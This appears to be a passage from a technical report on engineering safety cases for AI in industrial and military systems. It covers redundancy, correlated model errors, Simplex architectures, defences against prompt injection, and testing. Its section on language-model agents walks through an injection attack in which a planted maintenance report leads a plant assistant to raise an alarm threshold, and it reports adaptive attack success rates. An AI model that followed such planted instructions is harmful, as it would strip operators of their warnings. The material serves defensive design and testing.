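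| Different sensors, such as a float switch and a pressure gauge | The weakness of one measuring principle | A power cut, ice, a technician who calibrates both wrongly |

Duplicating a component protects well against wear, because two valves seldom jam at the same time. It doesn't protect against software design faults, because every copy contains them. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, carried two identical navigation units. A number too large for their software to handle shut down the backup and, a fraction of a second later, the active unit, and the rocket was lost.

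Nuclear plants have had similar faults. In 1994, engineers at Turkey Point in Florida found a software fault in the sequencers, the devices that start emergency equipment in the right order. The fault could make a sequencer ignore a real emergency signal during a self-test, and all four sequencers had it. *GURU*, citing Liu and Ma, identifies faults shared by identical copies as the main common-cause concern in nuclear plants' digital controls, and diverse design as the established defence. It gives no count of events, so a designer cannot use it to check the 10 per cent figure.

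Partitions can stop one channel's software from disturbing the other's, but they do not help when both channels work as designed and still cannot handle the conditions. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that using different sensing principles can reduce such shared weaknesses but not eliminate them.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

N-version programming is one proposed defence against shared design faults. Separate teams each write a version of the same program, and a voter takes the majority's answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two US universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same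 specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then all of them ran on the same million random cases.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight failed. Independent failures would have produced about 127 cases with two or more failures, by the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

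About half the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as zero. The shared faults that the researchers first analysed all appeared in programs from both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them. Some parts of the problem were probably harder than others.

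The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that calculations that assume independent failures can overstate the reliability of N-version programming, not that the technique is useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. The agents used 23 models to write 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million cases, while about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different vendors made this mistake in all three languages.

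Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and found that voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. The worst groups still failed 419 times because at least two of their members were wrong on the same cases.

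### How often learned models make the same mistakes

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic trained image classifiers with separate data, designs and starting values. Even the most different networks had an error correlation close to 0.60, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always fail together. With this correlation, two channels that each fail once per thousand demands would fail together about six times per 10,000, so the second channel would prevent only 40 per cent of the first channel's failures. Feeding the networks different views of the same object, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more but did not make their errors independent. The experiments used small academic datasets, so 0.60 is only a rough guide to a real perception system.

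Different language models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so better models may not solve the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions, and gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

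When models share errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but voting could not identify which one.

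These studies measure different things on different tasks, so none of their figures can replace the 10 per cent in a plant's calculation. But they show that two models coming from different suppliers is weak evidence that they will fail independently.

### Perception Simplex

A learned model and a geometric calculation have less in common than two learned models. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, pair them in a self-driving car. The learned system drives. Beside it, a simple program uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. The program calculates the slope between neighbouring points, starting from the road, and treats a change of more than 10 degrees as the start of an obstacle. The two work together as follows:

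1. The geometric program lists the obstacles it has found.
2. A checker looks for each of them among the learned system's detections.
3. If one is missing, the checker works out whether the car and the obstacle could meet before the car can stop.
4. If they could, the car brakes. Otherwise the learned system stays in control.

The geometric program only has to locate an obstacle, not identify it as a pedestrian or a lorry. This made it simple enough for the researchers to prove how tall an obstacle must be for the program to detect it at a given distance. The car must then drive slowly enough to stop within that distance. In their simulation, the speed limit was 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h, which allows the car to stop in about 21 m. The proof covers the step that separates obstacles from the road, but not the later steps that filter out noise.

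The researchers tested the geometric program on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. Of 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk, an automatic comparison marked 163 as possible misses. The researchers inspected these by eye and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the program had detected in two pieces, which left no real misses. Finding no misses among 7,565 independent obstacles would still be consistent with a true miss rate of about 1 in 2,500, and the evidence here is weaker because many of the obstacles were the same objects in successive frames.

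In 800 simulated runs, the researchers made the learned system miss a vehicle in the car's path. Below the speed limit, the car did as well as one that braked from the start. The researchers observed some extra braking in normal driving but did not report a false-alarm rate. The guarantee also requires working lidar and obstacles that are stationary or moving away. Dense fog can cut the lidar's range from 100 m to 1 m, so the guarantee no longer holds at any useful speed.

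### Synergistic Simplex

Perception Simplex can stop the car for an obstacle that is near its path but not in it. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce these stops by letting the two layers exchange information. The learned system sends lane positions to the safety layer. The car then brakes for a missed obstacle in its own lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane and does not react to those further away. The safety layer can also report a missed obstacle to the learned system and let it plan a new route. In that case, the safety layer brakes only if the new plan is unsafe.

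The team tested the first link in a driving simulator, with a stationary obstacle that the learned system always missed. Each system made ten runs in each situation:

| System | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle near the car's lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

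The lane information cut the number of unfinished routes from nine to three. The researchers placed the obstacle where it would provoke needless stops, so these results do not give rates for ordinary driving. Ten runs without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate of up to 26 per cent. In a separate simulator that tested the second link, the car planned a path past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs. The team has not tested both links together.

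The safety layer may use a learned output only if it neither feeds the obstacle detector nor depends on it. Lane detection meets this rule, but here the lanes and obstacles come from the same network and sensors. Glare could make the network miss an obstacle and also misplace the lane boundary, so that the car releases the accelerator but does not brake when it should. Perception Simplex would still brake. The analysis in Synergistic Simplex confirms that its design carries more risk when both functions fail, and treats this case as outside the guarantee.

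These results apply most directly to a taxiing aircraft, which moves slowly and can stop. Even if it could brake as hard as the simulated car, an aircraft landing at 70 m/s would need over 320 m to stop, which is far beyond the lidar's range. An aircraft in flight cannot stop at all. Plants can use the same method of reducing the safety question to something a simple device can check, such as the tank's level. Some questions can't be reduced this way. A commander, for example, has to know whether a vehicle is friendly as well as where it is.

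### Voting and disagreement

With several channels, designers must decide how many need to detect danger before the system acts. The table uses the same channels as before, each missing one demand in a thousand.

| Rule | Misses per million demands, independent | Misses with 10% common cause | False trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1,000 | 1,000 | As for one channel |
| Either of two | 1 | 101 | About double |
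| Both of two | 2,000 | 1,900 | Far fewer |
| Two of three | 3 | 102 | Fewer |

Two-out-of-three voting is a common compromise because one faulty channel can neither block the protection nor trigger it. The voter can fail too, and *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) points out that adding channels can never make the system more reliable than its voter.

When two channels disagree, their readings alone don't show which is right. If one answer is safer, the system can act on it, as Perception Simplex does when it brakes for an obstacle that only one detector reports. Knight and Leveson describe two early examples. The Airbus A310's flap control compared two programs and disconnected if they differed for too long, and Swedish railway signals turned red when their channels disagreed.

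If the tank's sensors read 3.9 and 4.7 m and overflow is the only hazard, the system should act on the higher reading and close the inlet. If the tank also feeds a cooling circuit, neither reading is safe to assume for long, so the system needs a third source, such as the flow meters, to identify which sensor has failed.

### Using one AI model to check another

Suppose the command-support tool wrongly leaves a unit out of one summary in 100, and a second language model catches nine out of ten of these errors. One summary in 1,000 would still be wrong. If the second model instead shares the first one's blind spot in 60 per cent of the cases and catches nine out of ten of the rest, 6.4 summaries in 1,000 would still be wrong.

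Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one. A test of the checker can miss this weakness if another model supplies the reference answers, so engineers have to measure the checker against answers they know to be right.

Giving the checker different information may help more than choosing a different model. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates three AI reviewers that approve an action by a two-thirds majority. When all three relied on the same faulty evidence, they approved an unsafe action 97.3 per cent of the time, and using different models reduced this only to 96.8 per cent. With separate sources of evidence, the rate fell to 6.7 per cent. These dependencies were built into the simulation, so the figures illustrate the logic and do not predict how real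 models would behave.

In the command-support tool, a checker that reads the same intercepted message can follow the same planted instruction. Conventional software could compare the list of units in the summary with the list on the map. It would catch a missing unit without interpreting the text, although it would miss an error in the map. A second model is more useful for faults that no rule describes, such as misleading emphasis. A person can review the summaries it flags, but its approval should not replace human review.

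### Is the extra channel worth it?

Even if 10 per cent of one channel's failures have causes that also disable the second, adding the second channel prevents nine out of ten failures, including some from faults that nobody predicted. Making a single channel ten times more reliable would achieve the same in theory, but proving the improvement could take ten times as many tests.

Diversity also adds work for as long as the system runs. Two learned models need two sets of tests and, where possible, separate training data. Each channel adds false trips, spare parts and another chance of a maintenance mistake. For example, if the owner adds the larger pump that lowers the takeover level from 4.60 to 4.46 m, technicians have to change both channels. If they forget one, the tank effectively has only one channel again, and the mistake may stay hidden until the other channel fails.

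For the tank, the best second channel is probably a float switch that closes a separate spring-loaded valve without software. It is cheap and shares little with the monitor. Different technicians should test the two channels on different days, so that one person's mistake does not disable both.

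## Using language models and agents

The tank's optimiser and monitors work with numbers, which conventional software can check against a range. A language model works with free text, such as maintenance reports and intercepted messages, and a range check cannot separate safe text from dangerous text. The risk is greater with an agent, which is a language model connected to tools. Tools are functions in conventional software that fetch data, send messages or change settings. The model chooses a tool, receives the result and chooses its next step.

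*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares agents on seven dimensions: how far their inputs can be trusted, how sensitive their data are, who defines the workflow, what actions they can take, what they remember, which tools they have, and how users interact with them. More flexibility on any of these gives an attacker more opportunities. Designers can often remove flexibility that the job doesn't need. For example, an assistant at an industrial plant may have little use for memory that persists between sessions, where an attacker's instruction could survive for months.

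### Why text can carry commands

Databases once had a similar problem. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name on a web form, and the database carries it out. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately.

Language models do not separate instructions from data, as David C (2025) of Britain's NCSC explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A model treats its whole input as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark untrusted text or train the model to give it less weight. Both make attacks harder, but the model may still follow instructions in that text. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed. He advises designers to assume that an attacker could use any tool the model can call, and to avoid language models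 where they cannot accept the remaining risk.

Suppose the tank's operators have an assistant that can read maintenance reports, look up measurements and change alarm settings. An attack could go like this:

1. An attacker with a contractor's stolen password files a report on the level sensor. Among the ordinary notes is an instruction to raise the high-level alarm from 4.2 to 4.9 m.
2. The shift supervisor asks the assistant to go through the week's reports and deal with anything outstanding.
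3. The assistant fetches the report, and its text joins the supervisor's request in the model's input.
4. The model treats the planted instruction as part of the job and calls the tool that changes alarm settings.
5. The tool checks only that the request comes from the assistant's account, which has permission, and changes the alarm.

The trust boundary between steps 4 and 5 should have stopped the attack. Nobody can guarantee what the model will do in step 4, but the tool is conventional software and could refuse any alarm change that an engineer has not approved. The attack alone would not overflow the tank, because the overflow protection accepts no messages, but the operators would lose their early warning. The attacker could do this without access to the control network, by leaving text where the assistant would read it.

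### Defences outside the model

| Defence | In the plant assistant | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | It can look up reports and measurements but change nothing | A misleading summary, or a leak if it can also send messages |
| Separate models | One model plans without seeing the reports, and another reads them but has no tools | The second model extracts a false value |
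| Source tracking | Software labels each value with the document it came from | The software loses a label, or a trusted source is wrong |
| Fixed tool list | It has four approved tools and cannot add others | Misuse of an approved tool |
| Typed commands | A target level is a single number | A harmful number within the permitted range |
| Rule checker outside the model | Conventional software rejects any alarm change without a valid work order | Harm that no rule describes |
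| Human approval | An engineer confirms each change | The engineer approves out of habit or relies on a misleading summary |

Fixed permissions can be too generous, because the same assistant may work for a supervisor and read text from a stranger. David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. After opening the contractor's report, the assistant could do only what the contractor can, which does not include changing alarms.

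*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) applies a similar rule to agents that pass work to other agents. An agent may use a permission only if everyone before it in the chain also has that permission. Suppose the supervisor may read reports, change targets and send messages, a planning agent may read reports and change targets, and a reporting agent may read reports and send messages. If the supervisor gives a job to the planning agent, which passes part of it to the reporting agent, the reporting agent may only read reports.

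Some permissions are dangerous only in combination, so Tallam's design tracks what an agent has already done. An agent that has read confidential network diagrams could lose the right to send messages outside the plant for the rest of the session. Besides allowing or refusing a request, the checker can narrow it, pause it or refer it to a person. In tests of the part that makes these decisions, each decision took less than ten microseconds, so speed should not be an obstacle. Tallam has not tested the full architecture on a live agent under attack.

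Records of repeated refused tool calls can also reveal an attack before it succeeds, because attackers often need several attempts to find wording that works.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning") combines several of these defences. Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published it in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026) builds on CaMeL and describes how CaMeL works. Suppose the supervisor asks the assistant to send the workshop the next calibration date from the latest sensor report.

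1. A planning model receives the supervisor's request but never sees the report. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of the Python language:

```
report = latest_report("level sensor")
date   = read_text(report, "next calibration date")
send_message("workshop", date)
```

2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program. Only the interpreter can call tools.
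3. The interpreter fetches the report and gives it to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return the date.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. The date's label names the contractor's report as its source.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the tool's name, the values and their labels to a policy, a small piece of code that allows or denies the call. One policy might let workshop staff receive dates from contractors' reports, while another might forbid any alarm change that uses a value from such a report.

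The planning model wrote the program without reading the report, so an instruction in the report cannot add a step to the program. The attacker can still change the date, and if the policy allows dates from contractors, the false date will reach the workshop.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) measures this weakness. Attacks with false data succeeded in 49.1 per cent of cases without CaMeL and in 23.1 per cent with CaMeL and its normal policies. One reason some attacks still succeeded was that the software lost a value's label when the quarantined model extracted the value from a document. A strict version that also tracked indirect influences between values blocked every attack, but complete policies are much harder to write for real systems.

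CaMeL also has difficulty with tasks that nobody can plan in advance. An instruction such as "Do whatever the report recommends" requires the planning model to know the report's contents, which CaMeL is designed to withhold from it.

### Results under attack

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested CaMeL and rival designs on AgentDojo, a standard set of banking, messaging and travel tasks in which the agent may read planted instructions. Their attacker was another language model, which revised the planted text over six rounds and learned only how often each version had worked. The rivals limit the agent in different ways:

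- Progent restricts tool calls with a policy based on the user's request, which it can update as the agent works.
- DRIFT also restricts tool calls, and uses a language model to judge whether text the agent reads conflicts with the user's task.
- ROPE allows a sensitive value, such as a payee, only if software can trace it back to the user.

The table gives results for two of the five models in the study. The task figures come from runs without an attack.

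| Design | Attacks succeeding, GPT-4o-mini | Tasks completed, GPT-4o-mini | Attacks succeeding, GPT-5.4-mini | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 52.4% | 66.7% | 8.7% | 77.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 26.3% | 1.8% | 52.6% |
| ROPE | 4.4% | 59.6% | 1.8% | 66.7% |
| DRIFT | 6.4% | 49.1% | 1.0% | 50.9% |
| Progent | 7.7% | 63.2% | 1.5% | 73.7% |

CaMeL gave the best protection overall, but it lowered task completion by 25 to 51 percentage points across the five models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss on AgentDojo as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. The new results only partly support that prediction. The loss was smaller with GPT-5.4-mini than with GPT-4o-mini, but it was largest with DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which completed the most tasks without a defence.

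Progent looks like the best compromise in this table, but it did badly on a second, more open-ended set of tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, it completed 6.7 per cent of them, compared with 46.7 per cent without a defence, and let 12.7 per cent of attacks through. ROPE completed 43.3 per cent and let 2.9 per cent through. Four of ROPE's five authors also worked on AutoDojo, so an independent comparison would be useful. Filters that try to recognise malicious text often became much less effective once the attacker could adapt the wording.

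Attacks also succeeded more often when the user's request was less specific. Without a defence, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 32 per cent of cases when the user specified the action and all its details, 61 per cent when some details came from a document, and 79 per cent when the document determined the action itself, although that last group had only 24 cases. The supervisor's request to "deal with anything outstanding" belongs in the last group. A plant can reduce its risk by training staff to name the action they want.

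Some models now resist most of these attacks without any help. Only 1.8 per cent succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, and CaMeL reduced this to 0.5 per cent. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1.8 per cent chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

1 − 0.982^100 ≈ 0.84,

or 84 per cent. At 0.5 per cent it would still be about 39 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, and all these tasks come from offices, so the figures say little about the risk at a particular plant. They do show why a low attack rate is not enough to justify giving a model a dangerous tool.

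### The Perseverance drives

In December 2025, NASA let a language model plan two drives for its Perseverance rover on Mars. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that radio signals take too long to reach Mars for anyone to steer the rover live. Human planners normally mark a route with waypoints, usually no more than 100 m apart, and the rover follows them. For these drives, Anthropic's Claude models analysed images and slope data from orbit, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and generated the waypoints.

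Engineers then ran the commands through a digital twin, a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them to Mars. The rover drove 210 m on 8 December and 246 m on 10 December.

NASA describes the Mars rover's route as planned without input from human route planners. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. In one narrow corridor, ground-level photographs showed sand ripples more clearly than the images from orbit. The model had not seen these photographs, and the engineers divided that part of the route more finely. The rover's own navigation system steers around obstacles between waypoints.

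A simulation, a human review and the rover's own navigation therefore checked the model's output. The human review also added information that the model lacked. The engineers estimate that this method could halve their planning time. However, two successful drives are too few to establish a failure rate, and they did not test resistance to prompt injection because the model worked from NASA's own data.

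### GURU

*GURU* (November 2026) describes a system that automates engineering work, such as simulating the airflow around an aircraft. Its vendor, MSBAI, wrote the paper. The design limits the language model to translating an engineer's request into records with defined types and units, and helping people review evidence. Other learned models propose settings for the simulation. A rules engine checks each consequential action against fixed limits, and can block it, start a fallback or refer it to a person. Conventional physics software then runs the simulation and determines whether it has converged, or settled on a stable answer.

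| Version | Simulations that converged |
|---|---|
| Earlier system | 0.75% |
| New grid generator, random settings | 39% |
| New grid generator, learned settings | 74% |

The last figure comes from one attempt at each of 100 cases, all using aircraft shapes that were new to the system. Just over half of the improvement came from replacing the grid generator, the conventional tool that divides the space around the aircraft into small cells. MSBAI did not record how many different shapes the cases included, so they may be less varied than one would expect from 100 cases.

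This is good evidence of engineering productivity, because engineers waste less time and computing power on failed simulations, but it is weak evidence of safety. A simulation can converge on an answer that is wrong for the real aircraft, and one that fails to converge harms nobody. In one case, a learned model gave a simulation a 90 per cent chance of success, but the physics software showed that it had failed. The check worked because engineers could safely let the simulation fail. A reactor needs a check that rejects a bad command before anyone carries it out, which MSBAI still lists as a research target.

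In another of the paper's experiments, which simulated teams of aircraft, further training raised the mission success rate from 56 to 70 per cent, but the share of runs with a collision also rose, from 2.1 to 3.9 per cent. Keeping aircraft apart was only one of the controller's goals, and no independent check enforced a minimum distance.

### Military decision support

Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, set out a design for Brazil's armed forces. A coordinating agent divides a commander's request among specialised agents, each with access to only some of the data and tools. The permissions depend on the type of work:

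| Type of work | What the agents may do | What stays with people |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Search and combine non-sensitive data, write reports | Any change to operational systems |
| Strategic | Analyse intelligence and prepare scenarios | All decisions |
| Operational | Combine command data and propose courses of action | Approval by the operational commander |
| Tactical | Use live sensor data to give alerts and suggestions | Any action that affects weapon systems |

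The design requires the system to accept instructions only from authenticated sources in the chain of command and to log each one for later audit. Authentication would stop the command-support tool from following orders in an intercepted message. But a genuine report from a friendly unit may quote an enemy message, and the unit's digital signature will cover the quotation too. Software should therefore authenticate orders through a separate channel and treat the text of every report as data, whoever signed it.

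Each recommendation must also come with the evidence behind it. For the command-support tool, a useful record would contain the original reports, the model's version, its tool calls, the draft summary and the commander's decision. If the final summary omitted a unit, investigators could then tell whether the reports never mentioned it, the model left it out or an editor removed it.

The approval points come before any effect on operational or weapon systems, but a commander who approves a route may already be relying on a summary that nobody checked. A further approval point could require someone to compare the most important facts, such as the positions of friendly units, with the original reports. The approver's time and attention would still limit how much protection approval provides.

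Braga and colleagues have not built a prototype. They propose to test one in a simulated exercise and measure, among other things, how often attacks succeed, how often people override the agents and how long approval takes. The last two figures would be particularly useful together, because a commander who approves every recommendation within a few seconds is probably not checking them.

### How far to trust a language model

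*GURU* argues that a model that is right on average can still break a hard limit, so there is reason to keep even accurate language models out of consequential decisions. Average accuracy is even less useful when there are attackers, because they choose the cases the model faces. The paper concludes that language models should not be used to automate consequential safety decisions, which is close to CISA's advice for industrial plants.

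The case for bounded use of language models starts with the fact that people also miss warnings when they have hundreds of reports to read. A good summary may help them notice one. Models are improving, and some already resist most injected instructions. Designs such as CaMeL can limit the damage when a model does follow one. The Perseverance drives show that a model can do useful work in a demanding job when its proposals pass through several checks.

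The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because much depends on whether something outside the model can check the result. For the tank, a language model could read weather warnings and propose a target level, because the controller can handle any target between 1.5 and 4.0 m. It should not be able to change alarm settings, since a bad change could go unnoticed until the alarm failed to sound. A better model would make a bad change less likely, but the plant would still have no independent way to catch one.

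A battlefield summary is harder to constrain because conventional software cannot check whether it gives each threat the right weight. The language model can still save the commander time by finding and organising the reports, provided the commander reads the originals before making a decision that could lead to deaths.

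## Testing the whole system

The tank can overflow even when the controller, the monitor and the float switch each pass their own tests, for instance because the monitor's command reaches the valve ten seconds later than the takeover calculation assumes. Engineers therefore also have to test the assembled system, and they do so in stages so that cheap tests find most of the faults before the AI controls real equipment.

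### The order of tests

| Stage | What engineers must show at the tank before moving on |
|---|---|
| Analysis | Every hazard has a limit, a way to detect it and a response, and the takeover level allows for every delay |
| Simulation | The simulated tank never overflows, even with the worst commands and with failed parts |
| Real hardware, simulated plant | The real controller and monitor give the same results, and the monitor's command reaches the valve within 10 seconds |
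| Parallel running without authority | On live data, the optimiser's targets are sensible and the monitor rarely raises false alarms |
| Limited authority | With targets between 2.0 and 3.0 m, the level behaves as predicted and the protection never has to act |
| Full use | Activations of the protection stay within the risk budget for as long as the system runs |

Simulation can cover more conditions than other kinds of testing, but it can't cover them all. In He and Schumann's tests of a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, each simulated run down the runway took about three minutes. Testing every combination of five conditions, with ten values for each, would take 100,000 runs, or about 208 days on one computer. Their software instead builds a statistical model from the completed runs and uses it to choose the next run likely to provide the most information.

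They also compared two networks. Tested alone, one had a small bias on one side of the centreline and the other made large errors on the opposite side. In the whole system, the aircraft taxied satisfactorily with either network because the steering controller tolerated the errors. Testing a component alone can therefore underestimate, as well as overestimate, how well the whole system will perform.

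Moving a model to real hardware can introduce new faults, partly because engineers often compress the model to fit a small processor. Thales recommends verifying the model on the development computers, then running the same test data on the hardware it will run on in service. The second round adds tests of the model's longest running time, delay, and use of memory and power.

An update sends the system back to an earlier stage, which depends on what has changed:

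| Change | Where testing restarts |
|---|---|
| New optimiser model with the same inputs and limits | Simulation of the optimiser |
| New message format | Analysis of the interface |
| New monitor or fallback software | Analysis, including any proof |
| Slower valve or larger pump | The takeover calculation |
| New operating system or processor schedule | Timing tests on the real hardware |

Engineers who replace the optimiser do not need to repeat the tests of the monitor and the valve, provided those tests never depended on the old optimiser behaving well. However, the new optimiser may trigger the protection more often, so engineers have to restart the count of activations from zero.

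### Fault injection

Fault injection means causing faults on purpose to see how the rest of the system responds. For a system with AI, the most useful test replaces the AI with a small program that sends the worst possible commands. The AI might behave well throughout a month of tests, leaving the limits placed on it and its fallback untested. The replacement program tests both within minutes, and the results remain valid for the next version of the model.

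The most extreme command is not always the worst one. The protection has plenty of time to react if a program commands maximum inflow when the tank is empty, but very little if the program holds the level just below the takeover point and then opens the valve. Engineers can guess at such sequences or have a computer search for them in simulation. According to *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), open-source tools for this kind of search already exist and could transfer directly to defence, but tests with jamming, false signals and blocked sensors are still a next step.

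Testers then reconnect the optimiser and interfere with its messages by delaying, freezing and corrupting them. Because the controller would normally stop a bad request, they also have to make the controller itself fail, or they will never test the overflow protection. On the real hardware with a simulated tank, the tests could be:

| Injected fault | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| The replacement program requests 5.0 m every second | The controller rejects every request and returns to 2.5 m after 65 minutes |
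| It swings the target up and down as fast as it can | The target moves by at most 0.5 m every 20 minutes, and the protection never acts |
| Messages arrive 6 seconds late | The controller rejects them, and they do not reset its timeout |
| The optimiser freezes and repeats its last message | The controller ignores the repeats and returns to 2.5 m after 65 minutes |
| Messages contain "not a number" or have the wrong length | The controller rejects them, and they do not reset its timeout |
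| The controller fails with the inlet fully open | The monitor closes the shut-off valve, and the level stays below 5.00 m |
| The monitor's sensor also freezes | The same |

The last test is easy to pass by accident. Suppose the sensor freezes while the tank fills at the maximum rate, and the comparison with the flow meters closes the valve. That comparison detects the fault at the fifth check, after 25 seconds. Sending the command takes 5 seconds and closing the valve takes 60, so the level rises by

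(25 s + 5 s + 60 s) × 0.005 m/s = 0.45 m.

If the sensor freezes at 4.20 m, the level stops at 4.65 m and the system passes. If it freezes at 4.59 m, the level reaches 5.04 m and the tank overflows. The takeover level of 4.60 m allows for a slow valve and an inaccurate sensor, but not for a sensor that freezes just below that level. The designer could rely on the float switch in this case, or lower the takeover level to 4.50 m, which also allows for a sensor that reads 0.05 m too low.

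Some tests need real water, because a simulated tank cannot reveal a worn valve. Technicians can temporarily set the takeover level to 3.0 m, let the tank fill until the protection acts, and still have 2 m to spare. The test procedure must end with a check that someone has restored the normal setting.

### Red-team tests

Fault injection covers the faults that engineers think of, while a red team looks for others and can combine several small weaknesses. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that most red-teaming of AI looks for flaws in the model and neglects the system around it. The paper proposes testing at both levels, with teams that include more than AI specialists.

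A system-level test of the tank would give the red team full control of the optimiser and several weeks to try to make the tank overflow. A second goal could be to force the fallback to take over. The report should record how much access the team had and how long each attack took, because "no successful attack" means little without those details.

DARPA set up the SABER programme to test whole military AI systems. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that an attacker can target the surroundings, sensors, data links and development process as well as the model. The team plans to spend four months preparing and nine months running exercises against uncrewed ground vehicles, then repeat the exercises with drones and write up its methods.

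Two details of the plan would suit other programmes. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that the red team will receive different amounts of information about the target, to measure how much inside knowledge helps. The team must also consider effects on several sensors, such as a vehicle's cameras and lidar. An attack that works only on the cameras may have no effect if the vehicle also relies on lidar.

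No SABER results are public yet. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military and Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reports that BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract, and Kitware (2026) announced a two-year contract in May that includes field tests. DARPA's *SABER* describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown", because researchers have demonstrated attacks mostly under controlled conditions, and DARPA considers combined attacks underexplored.

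The published results from defence therefore come mostly from conventional systems. The HACMS helicopter withstood its red team, but many other systems have not. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office reported that one two-person team needed an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to take full control of it. In another case, the developers had fixed only one of 20 weaknesses that earlier testers had found. Adding an AI component does not remove such weaknesses, so a red team should look for them before it tries more exotic attacks.

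### What a run of successes can show

Suppose a system runs for *n* hours without a failure. If failures occur at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of such a clean record is e^(−λ*n*). The highest rate that still gives this record a 5 per cent chance is

λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails no more than once in ten million hours, engineers would need to run it for about 30 million hours without a failure. That would take more than 3,400 years for one system running day and night, or about 3.4 years for 1,000 systems. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours.

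Short test programmes leave much more room for doubt. Even if none of the X-62A's 21 flights in the dogfight programme breached a safety limit, the upper bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 0.13,

or a breach on 13 per cent of flights. The engineers also changed the software between flights, so the flights did not all test the same system. Any update weakens the evidence in this way unless there is a good argument that the new version is at least as safe as the old one.

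Simulation can supply millions of test hours cheaply, but the bound then applies to the simulated system. Good evidence from other sources, such as a careful design process, can justify fewer hours of testing, but the safety claim then rests more on that evidence than on the test record.

The tank's protection is much easier to test than the optimiser because the protection only has to act on demand, and the tank's risk budget allows it one failure per thousand demands. About 3,000 demands without a failure would show that it meets this limit. At three minutes each on a simulated tank, they would take just over six days. The demands have to resemble real ones, and the tests don't measure how the valve ages.

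### Proving the small parts

For stricter targets, mathematical proof can replace some testing, but only for parts that are small enough. The tank's monitor measures the level in millimetres, from −50 to 5,050. If its decision depends only on the current reading and the one before, there are about 26 million pairs of readings, and an ordinary computer can check them all in seconds.

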